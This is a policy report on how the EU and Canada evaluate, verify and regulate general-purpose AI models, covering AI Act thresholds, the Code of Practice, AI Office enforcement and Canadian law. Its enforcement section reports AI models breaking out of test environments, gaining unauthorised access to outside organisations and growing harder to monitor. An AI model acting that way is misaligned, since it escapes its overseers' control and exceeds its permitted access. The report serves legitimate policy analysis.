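# Cooperation between the European Union and Canada on evaluating, verifying and securing AI models

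## What the EU and Canada have agreed, and who would do the work

The European Union and Canada cooperate on artificial intelligence, including the testing of AI models, under a series of political agreements that began with a Digital Partnership in November 2023. The EU regulates general-purpose models under its AI Act of 2024, while Canada has relied mainly on voluntary commitments from companies and on a research institute. In December 2025 the two sides said they meant to bring their AI safety bodies into closer contact and would explore whether each could one day accept some of the other's checks on products that contain AI. As worded, neither plan would make a test of an AI model done in one jurisdiction valid in the other.

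### The terms, and an example

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, together with instructions for calculating with them. To train a model, its developer has a computer adjust the numbers repeatedly until the model produces good outputs for the examples in its training data. Nobody programs a model's abilities line by line, so even the developer has to test the model to learn what it can do. Companies build products such as chatbots and coding assistants around a model by adding their own filters, tools and instructions. The AI Act uses the category "general-purpose AI model" for models that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the market is its provider.

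A team in Montréal might test whether a general-purpose model could help an unskilled person break into a computer network. Officials in Brussels who supervise the same model might then want to use the result.

In an evaluation, the team measures what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The result applies only to the version tested and the conditions of that test. A low score may mean that the testers didn't try hard enough as easily as it may mean that the model is harmless.

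Verification means checking that a claim about a model is true. The officials in Brussels will want to know that the model tested in Montréal is the one Europeans are now using, not an earlier version or a copy without its safeguards. They may also want to check that the team ran the test it described. Even an excellent evaluation is of little use to them if nobody can establish these things.

A conformity assessment is a formal check, by a product's manufacturer or an outside body, that the product meets legal requirements. Unlike an evaluation, which produces a measurement, it results in a pass or a fail. EU law requires one for high-risk AI systems, such as the software in some medical devices. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the next section covers. The Montréal team's work, however thorough, is therefore not a conformity assessment.

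Officials in Brussels can rely on the result, meaning they use it as evidence but still decide for themselves. They may give it little weight, ask for the logs, or repeat part of the test. They need no treaty for this, but they do need the report and the right to read it. Mutual recognition goes much further. Each side accepts the other's assessment results as if they were its own, so the EU would give up the option of disagreeing in individual cases. Governments therefore want to agree beforehand which bodies are competent to assess and what they assess against. Accreditation is the official confirmation that a testing or certification body is competent. Canada and the EU already recognise each other's conformity assessments for some groups of ordinary products, under a protocol to CETA, their trade agreement. Assessors of those products work from written requirements. Evaluators testing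 for hacking ability have much less to go on, since they are still working out how to run such a test.

### The AI Office and the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The AI Office would do the work on the European side. It is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission created the office by a decision of 24 January 2024 and placed it inside its directorate-general for digital policy rather than making it an independent agency. The Commission funds the office from its own budget and takes its formal decisions, so a Canadian body that deals with the office is dealing with the regulator itself. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. It also announced five units, including one for AI safety, which is the natural counterpart for Canadian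 evaluators.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is Canada's federal body for AI safety research and testing. The government launched it in November 2024 within the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, with C$50 million over five years. Its research has two tracks. CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto, funds and coordinates projects by independent academics, and the National Research Council, the government's laboratory network, carries out projects that the government directs. Official Canadian documents shorten the institute's name to CAISI, which is also the abbreviation of a United States body.

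The Canadian institute has so far built its partnerships around research. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that the institute promised that sum for joint research with the British institute, and that Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models, agreed to collaborate with the Canadian institute on research. These arrangements are voluntary, whereas the AI Office supervises companies under a statute. The two bodies can share test methods and research findings without much trouble, but it would be harder to share information that a provider was legally compelled to give the AI Office.

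### The bilateral agreements, from 2023 to 2025

The EU and Canada launched their Digital Partnership on 24 November 2023. They agreed to work together on AI, secure international connectivity, cybersecurity, online platforms, digital identity and digital skills, according to a notice republished by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY). The list does not mention testing AI models. The partnership is a political framework, not a treaty, and its value for evaluators lies in the meetings that came out of it.

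Those meetings became more formal after the summit in Brussels on 23 June 2025, where Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a "Strategic Partnership of the Future" with the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission, António Costa and Ursula von der Leyen. The partnership, too, was a political commitment. Its most useful product for AI was the Digital Partnership Council, a ministerial forum. The leaders also decided to work towards a Digital Trade Agreement.

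The council first met in Montréal on 8 December 2025. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, chaired the meeting, which produced two AI texts. The first was a memorandum on AI, which they both signed. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025), the two sides agreed to increase cooperation on fundamental research and continue encouraging the use of AI in important economic sectors. They also agreed to share more information on standards, regulation and the training of skilled people, and to advance a G7 plan for AI adoption. Most of this concerns the use of AI. The commitment closest to evaluation is to share information on standards and regulation, which falls well short of sharing test results.

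The second text was the council's statement, published by the Government of Canada as *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). It contains two promises that are easy to confuse because both concern AI and appear in the same list.

In one promise, Canada and the EU plan to "deepen bilateral engagement on AI Safety" between the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the AI Office. They leave open the possibility of more detailed cooperation later, but they name no joint test or exchange of results and set no date. The stated purpose is to advance safety research and does not include supervision. The promise still concerns AI models, at least by implication, because the AI Office supervises models and the institute studies them. If the Montréal team's result ever reaches Brussels as evidence, it would most naturally go through this channel.

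The other promise is about products, such as a machine or a medical device with AI inside it. The two sides plan to advance their regulatory cooperation so as to launch "exploratory talks towards the potential future mutual recognition" of conformity assessment results for AI-enabled and cybersecurity products. They say this would follow the procedure in the AI Act and could use the CETA protocol. They would first have to open the talks, and recognition is only a possible outcome. If the talks fully succeeded, a manufacturer could use a Canadian body's certificate for such a product in Europe. That would not cover the test in Montréal, because a test of a general-purpose model is not a conformity assessment.

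A neighbouring item on cybersecurity is more concrete than the one on AI. The two sides plan technical talks on connected products (devices that link to a network), with "targeted workshops" on each other's legal frameworks, procedures and responsible bodies, including accreditation. Mutual recognition normally needs this kind of preparation, but the AI item includes nothing equivalent.

Several other entries in the statement touch on models. Canada and the EU intend to keep exchanging information about AI standards, including between the Standards Council of Canada and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new technology under a regulator's supervision. They also intend to keep working together in the international network of AI safety institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation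 and Science. They plan to give each other access to large AI computing facilities and to develop advanced models together for public purposes such as forecasting floods and wildfires, though the plan for joint development does not cover how they would test those models.

Neither the December statement nor the signed memorandum appears to be legally binding. Governments that want to create legal obligations usually call themselves "Parties" and write "shall". In the December statement, Canada and the EU are "Participants" who "intend" and "envisage", which is the usual wording for a text without legal force. The memorandum's status is a little less clear from the outside. Canada calls it a memorandum of understanding, while the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, calls it a Memorandum of Cooperation in *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*. Neither title settles its status, which depends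 on what the signatories intended. Canada's own summary describes the memorandum as announcing an "intent" to collaborate, and the safest reading is that it creates no enforceable duty. An evaluator therefore cannot use these texts to demand anything, but the AI Office and the institute could begin comparing methods without waiting for any parliament to ratify an agreement.

Canada referred to testing more directly in a declaration on AI with France than in either of the December promises. In the declaration, which the Government of Canada published before its institute opened, the two countries wrote that they would "collaborate on the evaluation and safety of AI models". But France cannot commit the AI Office, and the Commission is responsible for supervising general-purpose models.

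### The Alliance for the Future

At the most recent summit, in Montréal, the leaders launched the Canada-EU Alliance for the Future on 30 October 2026. The European Council's *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future* (2026) describes the alliance as a way to create "a common prosperity and economic security space". The joint statement is again a political document that sets out what the leaders "will" do and "aim to" do.

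The leaders address AI in paragraph 16, where they say they aim to bring their standards closer through CETA and will work together on digital infrastructure, including the technologies and capabilities that underpin AI. Their list includes trusted cloud and computing facilities, data, models and software. They treat models here as something the two economies need to have and control. Up to this point, the statement contains no commitment to evaluate models or verify claims about them. When the leaders discuss security in the preceding paragraphs, they mean defence, foreign interference in elections and public debate, and the reliability of supply chains, not protecting models from theft or tampering. Any basis for a testing arrangement under the Alliance would have to be in the text after this list.

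The announcements around the summit also emphasized capacity. Two weeks earlier, The Canadian Press' *As Americans play 'power game,' draft document shows Canada-EU response* (2026) described a leaked draft in which Ottawa and Brussels aimed to let Canadian companies bid for cloud and AI infrastructure contracts that usually go to European firms. A draft is weak evidence of what leaders agreed, but it shows what negotiators were working on. On the day of the summit, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) listed Canada's entry into the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, which runs shared supercomputers. Canadian researchers and businesses gain access to JUPITER, one of the most powerful of these machines in the world. Large evaluations need a lot of computing time, so this could in principle help Canadian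 evaluators, although the government presented it as support for research and industry.

Two other results of the summit may matter later. Negotiators concluded the Digital Trade Agreement, which is meant to become a legal agreement, unlike the statements. Canada and the EU are also working on a form of association short of full membership. According to Xinhua's *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"* (2026), they want to define the concept by their 2027 summit. Carney spoke of Canada as the EU's first "associate member" and said the two sides would settle the substance, scale and scope of that status over the coming months. Officials who want model testing on the agenda have an obvious opportunity to raise it before the 2027 summit.

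### The Call for Control and the talks of September 2026

The clearest joint statement on testing comes from outside the bilateral series. It is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which a group of leaders published in September 2026 during the United Nations General Assembly. "Frontier" models are the most capable of the day. The version on the Finnish president's website (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carries the names of leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Carney, and of von der Leyen as president of the Commission. Eight EU member states also signed in their own right. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed at that stage.

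The signatories refer to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models reach agreed levels of capability.

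This has some value for the Montréal example, but not much. The heads of Canada's government and the Commission have both endorsed independent evaluation before release, which makes it harder for either to treat the subject as the other side's concern. But they addressed their request to companies and the world at large and made no promises to each other, and a call of this kind has no legal force. It is weaker still because the United States and China, home to most of the developers of the strongest models, are absent.

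Alongside the Call, Canada was pressing for a new international body. Carney had raised with other leaders the idea of a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, and Solomon discussed it with ministers. Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, reported on 22 September that Solomon had spoken that day with his counterparts in the G7, the group of large advanced economies. The next day, Solomon said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). *Le Canada travaille avec des partenaires sur la sécurité de l'IA* (Le Journal de Joliette, 2026) interpreted his remarks to mean that Ottawa was not leading. The public evidence therefore does not support calling this a Canadian-led conference. The EU takes part in the G7 alongside the seven member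 countries, and the Commission normally attends meetings of G7 ministers. The EU was therefore likely present in these talks, but this usual practice does not confirm that it was.

The board had still not been set up by early December. Canada published a further joint declaration in November, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), and on 3 December Solomon told reporters in Ottawa that something needed to be set up very soon (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Until such a body exists, a Canadian result can reach Brussels only through contacts that the AI Office and the Canadian AI Safety Institute make themselves, or through the international network to which both sides belong.

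## Finding out what EU law requires of the model

A report from the Montréal team would go to officials who enforce the AI Act, so its usefulness to them depends on what the Act requires of the model in question. They must determine whether the model is general-purpose, whether it is on the EU market and whether it carries systemic risk. A Canadian evaluator can also use the answers to see whether the provider is already required to do its own testing for the AI Office.

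### Whether the Act covers the model

A model must display "significant generality" to count as general-purpose, according to the legal text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models*. Because that phrase leaves a lot to judgement, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. Under this rule, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can produce text or speech, or turn a written prompt into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess does not qualify, however much computing its training took.

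A provider places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. Selling access over the internet, offering a download and putting the model into the provider's own chatbot all count. The company's nationality makes no difference. If a Toronto developer clearly rules out any use in the EU and a German firm builds the model into a European product anyway, then under the guidelines, the German firm counts as the provider. A company that retrains someone else's model generally becomes a provider too if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

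A provider's duties also depend on when its model came onto the market. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The provider of an older model may therefore not have to comply yet when an evaluator tests it.

The Act does not cover models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release. That exception has become the main point of legal dispute in the AI Office's first cases.

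### Whether the model carries systemic risk

The Act imposes its heaviest duties on models with systemic risk, which comes from high-impact capabilities. The Act, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Applying that definition requires testing the model and its rivals, so the legislators added a presumption that a provider can check with arithmetic. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total.

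A common estimate of that total is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that make up the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Take an invented model with 110 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

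6 × (110 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6.6 × 10^24

This is about two-thirds of the way to the line, so the presumption does not apply. A second invented model has 400 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

The second model is more than three times over the line, and its provider has to treat it as a model with systemic risk.

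The provider of the smaller model should keep counting its training compute, because the total covers everything a developer does before release to make the model more capable, including later rounds of training and the production of artificial training data. Training on about 5.2 trillion more tokens would take this model past 10^25. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many large ones do, the formula should include only the active parameters. If the larger model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, the same training run would come to 3.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

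A provider whose model passes the computing threshold, or who knows that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computing used, the kinds of input and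 output the model handles, its results on capability tests and its reach. The Commission presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months or more after designation.

If the Montréal team's evaluation found that the 110-billion-parameter model was as good at breaking into networks as much larger ones, the Scientific Panel could use that finding in an alert, and the Commission could then impose the heavier duties. The Commission would not need a recognition agreement to do so.

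The Commission has to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. It was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the text of 27 July 2026. When the law was new, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. That cost falls as hardware and methods improve, so a fixed threshold covers more developers over time.

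### What providers have to do

Article 53 covers the provider of every general-purpose model, including the smaller one in the example. The provider has to write technical documentation about the model, its training and its testing, and hand it to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and has to publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the duties to write technical documentation and to inform companies that build on the model, unless the model carries systemic risk.

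None of this obliges a provider to test for dangerous abilities. If nobody has designated the smaller model, the Montréal team's result may be the only evidence of its hacking ability that the AI Office ever sees.

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A later section covers these duties. Article 55 does not prescribe a particular test or passing score, so providers have much more freedom than manufacturers have in a conformity assessment.

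A provider established outside the EU must also appoint, in writing, an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there (Article 54). The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the provider breaks its obligations, the representative must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. For a Canadian developer, the representative is the AI Office's first point of contact, but the developer remains responsible for its duties and any fine.

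### The Code of Practice

The articles are short, and the Code of Practice supplies most of the working detail. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. A provider that signs and follows the Code can use it to show compliance. One that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

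Under that chapter, a provider first writes a framework for judging risk, in which it defines levels of risk, states which levels it will accept and names the people responsible. For each model, the provider then looks for possible systemic risks. It must always consider four: loss of human control over the model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The provider works out how each risk could lead to harm, combines evaluation results with other evidence to estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm, and compares the estimate with the levels it set beforehand. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider has to reduce it or hold the model back.

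The evaluations have to be rigorous enough for others to reproduce. Testers must also put real effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing time to bring out a model's full ability. If a provider is worried about skilled criminals, for instance, its testers should try at least as hard as a skilled criminal would. The Code does not fix the questions or the scoring, so two providers can both follow it and produce scores that can't be compared.

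Providers also commit to using qualified independent evaluators alongside their own staff. They are exempt if they can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They are also exempt if they searched early and found nobody suitable, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. These are substantial exceptions, particularly in a field with few qualified evaluators. The Code does not require evaluators to be European, so the Montréal team could test the model as an outside evaluator. Its report would then go to Brussels with the provider's own documents.

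Those papers are called a Model Report. The provider normally sends it to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The report describes the model, the risks found, the evaluations and safeguards, and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes reports by outside evaluators. The provider has to update it when something important changes, for example when the model shows a new ability that undermines the original reasoning. The Model Report is the obvious document for an official to compare with a Canadian test result.

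The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. Its August 2025 list included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Providers of smaller models can also sign, so a signature does not show that a company has a model with systemic risk.

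### The AI Office's powers and their use so far

Providers had duties for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The AI Office still prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff question a provider and suggest improvements. It says it will use formal powers where these dialogues are not enough. The table lists those powers and every use of them publicly known by 6 December 2026.

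| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 providers from late August; requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, with more questions reported in November |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, and demand access to it | None |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
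| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None; press reports say formal proceedings are in preparation |

According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a provider risks a fine for breaking its duties, giving the Commission a false or incomplete answer, or refusing it access to a model. The Commission can evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Before ordering measures, it would usually talk to the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

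The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out detailed rules in July 2026. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if it preliminarily finds that the provider broke the law. In a case that could end in a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. It normally has five years from the conduct in question to impose the fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

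Under the same regulation, Canadians could also serve as outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. The Commission can choose these experts through an open call or take them directly from the Scientific Panel. At least 80% of the panel's members come from the EU and its closest European partners, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, which leaves some places for people from elsewhere. The regulation itself does not exclude Canadian experts, although a particular call might. Experts must be independent of providers, and the Commission considers shared staff and resources, as well as any contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. The Canadian institute's cooperation with Cohere could therefore be an obstacle, even if the model being evaluated belonged to another company.

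The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He concludes that the AI Office now expects companies to have their classification, documentation and representative in order. According to Cornelißen, one set of questions dealt with safety and security and the other with copyright and transparency, and most went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office. The Commission would not say at that stage whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

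OpenAI and Anthropic were already under scrutiny. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and a model from Anthropic had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Commissioner Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are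 becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Its spokesman had gone further in September, saying it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. That statement was a reminder of the Commission's powers under Article 93, not a use of them. Testing by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, does not count as a use of Article 92 either. ENISA had access to models from both companies by September, but Anthropic had voluntarily offered it access to an earlier model, and nothing suggests that the Commission compelled the later access.

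It is unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. Some lawyers doubt that it does, because the models were in testing and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is on the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still show a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release or use. The Commission's case looks stronger where the company later released the model, since it then owed an assessment that covered development. If a model never reached the market, the lawyers' reading seems hard to dispute. The outcome matters to the Montréal team because outside evaluators often test models before release, when the AI Office's authority is in doubt.

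### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU revised the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers over models began.

The Omnibus left the 10^25 threshold for general-purpose models unchanged and did not delay enforcement against their providers. Its main effect on the AI Office was to widen its remit. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office alone now supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, develop both. A result from a company's own chatbot with its filters on and a result from the bare model would therefore go to the same regulator.

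The delays concern high-risk AI systems, whose rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). They also affect the plan to explore mutual recognition for AI-enabled products, because manufacturers will not need conformity assessments under the postponed rules until those dates. Article 39, on foreign assessment bodies, is part of the Act's high-risk rules, not its rules for models.

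### Too heavy for developers, or too trusting of them

Critics in industry say the regime costs developers too much. The EU has accepted part of the complaint. Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the Omnibus as an attempt to simplify the Act, lighten its burden and address acknowledged problems in implementing it. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the Commission also wants to make the EU's technology sector more competitive.

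Defenders can answer that the expensive duties fall on few companies. A firm that spends tens of millions of euros on training a model can probably afford to test it, and a smaller provider mostly has to produce documents. The lawmakers who set out to reduce burdens in 2026 also chose not to postpone the model duties. This is a good answer for the largest developers, but it will become weaker if the compute threshold stays where it is, because cheaper training will bring smaller companies over it with models that are no longer exceptional. Providers can argue for an exception, which helps a little, but they have to do so for each model and the Commission can refuse.

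Other critics, including The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and several researchers and members of the European Parliament, argue in an open letter that the regime's most demanding duties rely too heavily on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk, the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and evaluation results. They also want it to go beyond information requests where necessary, to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

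The EU system adds several checks to providers' own testing. The Code brings in outside evaluators, staff can report violations through a confidential channel, and the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. These checks are substantial on paper, but the office has not publicly used its power to evaluate, and exceptions in the Code let some models reach the market without an outside test. The office also has limited capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement began. More than 30 providers received requests in the first month. For now, the critics are right that a provider's account of its own model often goes unchecked. A competent outside evaluation, from Montréal or elsewhere, would give officials independent evidence to compare with that account.

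## Finding out what Canada can require, and comparing the two

Canada has no law written for AI models. If the Montréal team found a dangerous hacking ability in a model, no federal AI statute would require the developer to have tested for it, to report it or to hold the model back. Existing Canadian law applies to developers more narrowly, mainly through rules on personal data and product claims. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets inside access to a company's models only if the company agrees.

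### The act that lapsed and the code that remained

The government tried to pass an AI law. In June 2022 it introduced Bill C-27, which combined new privacy rules with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the future of Canada's federal private-sector privacy law* describes the act as a framework for "high-impact" AI systems, with risk assessments, measures against bias, public reporting, ministerial orders and new offences. In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose systems. Those amendments are the closest Canada has come to the EU's approach.

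The bill never reached a final vote. Gowling WLG records that it died on 6 January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued. Prorogation ends a session and any unfinished government bills. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau obtained it on the day he announced his resignation, by which time the bill had been before Parliament for two and a half years. The present government has reintroduced the privacy half in a new form but not the AI half.

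That left a voluntary code. François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, had launched it in September 2023 as a stopgap. According to the AI Governance Tracker, an unofficial record of AI policy, the code sets six outcomes for advanced generative systems: safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, validity and robustness, and accountability. By March 2025, 51 organisations had signed, including Cohere, IBM, Mastercard and the bank CIBC.

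The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but a provider that ignores it must still comply with the AI Act. Canada imposes no equivalent duty on companies that ignore its code, and the code gives the institute no right to see the models of companies that sign it.

### The strategy and bills of 2026

The government published a new AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. It promises the institute another C$50 million to track emerging risks, advance technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). The government also plans a certification programme for trustworthy AI products and closer work with frontier developers on threats to national security. These plans put no duty on developers.

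The government is still consulting on whether to go further. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a consultation paper from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, invites views on five subjects, including better information about what AI systems can do and a way to track serious incidents. The department has not committed to legislating on any of them.

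Two bills from June 2026 would create binding rules, though not for models in general. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would require social media, chatbot and online services to protect children, act responsibly and be transparent, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), which says the law would be among the first in Canada to put direct safety duties on chatbot operators. These operators would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for users in crisis. DLA Piper (2026) warns that the scope of these obligations is largely unknown, because the government would set it later in regulations. In July, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) listed no activity beyond the bill's introduction. Even if it passes, the bill is a poor fit for the Montréal finding, because that finding concerns a model's hacking ability rather than a chatbot's conversations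 with vulnerable people.

Bill C-36 would replace the federal privacy law for businesses. A new commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Smart & Biggar's *Bill C-36*. For serious offences the ceiling would rise to C$25 million or 5%. BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (2026) reports that Solomon promised in September "a regulator with teeth" that could impose billions of dollars in fines. At 5%, a company would need annual revenue of C$20 billion before its maximum fine reached C$1 billion, so he must have meant the largest technology companies. The fines would punish the misuse of personal data, so they would not apply to a developer that respected privacy but released a dangerous model.

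### The general laws that reach models

Existing privacy law has already changed how one large developer trains its models. In May 2026, after a joint investigation, the federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Québec, British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had gathered too much personal information to train the early models behind ChatGPT and had not obtained valid consent. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, OpenAI has since retired those models and now uses a tool to detect and mask details such as names and phone numbers in training data. It also agreed to send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met its remaining commitments.

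The four regulators applied different laws and came to different conclusions. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators considered it unresolved, because their laws set different requirements for consent and OpenAI had trained its models on data scraped from the web. Québec's regulator also left the question of consent unresolved, so a developer can satisfy the federal commissioner and still have a legal problem in Québec.

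The investigation also showed how slow this route is. The regulators examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but not later models, according to the full report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The federal commissioner can demand evidence but cannot fine a company or give it a binding order. Québec's law is stronger and allows fines of up to C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. It also requires businesses to tell people when a decision about them was fully automated.

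Canada's Competition Act prohibits developers from making misleading claims about their models. It requires adequate and proper testing only if a developer makes a claim about its model's performance. A developer that advertised its model as useless to hackers, for example, would need tests to support the claim, and the Competition Bureau could ask a court to order the developer to produce its records.

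The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds government departments, not developers. Before a department uses an automated system to make or support administrative decisions, it must assess the likely impact and publish the assessment. It must also keep the right to access and test the system, including a supplier's proprietary software, for purposes such as an audit or investigation. This gives the government some access, but only to systems it buys. Human rights, copyright and criminal law also apply to AI, and medical devices that contain AI fall under the Food and Drugs Act.

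### How the institute gets models to test

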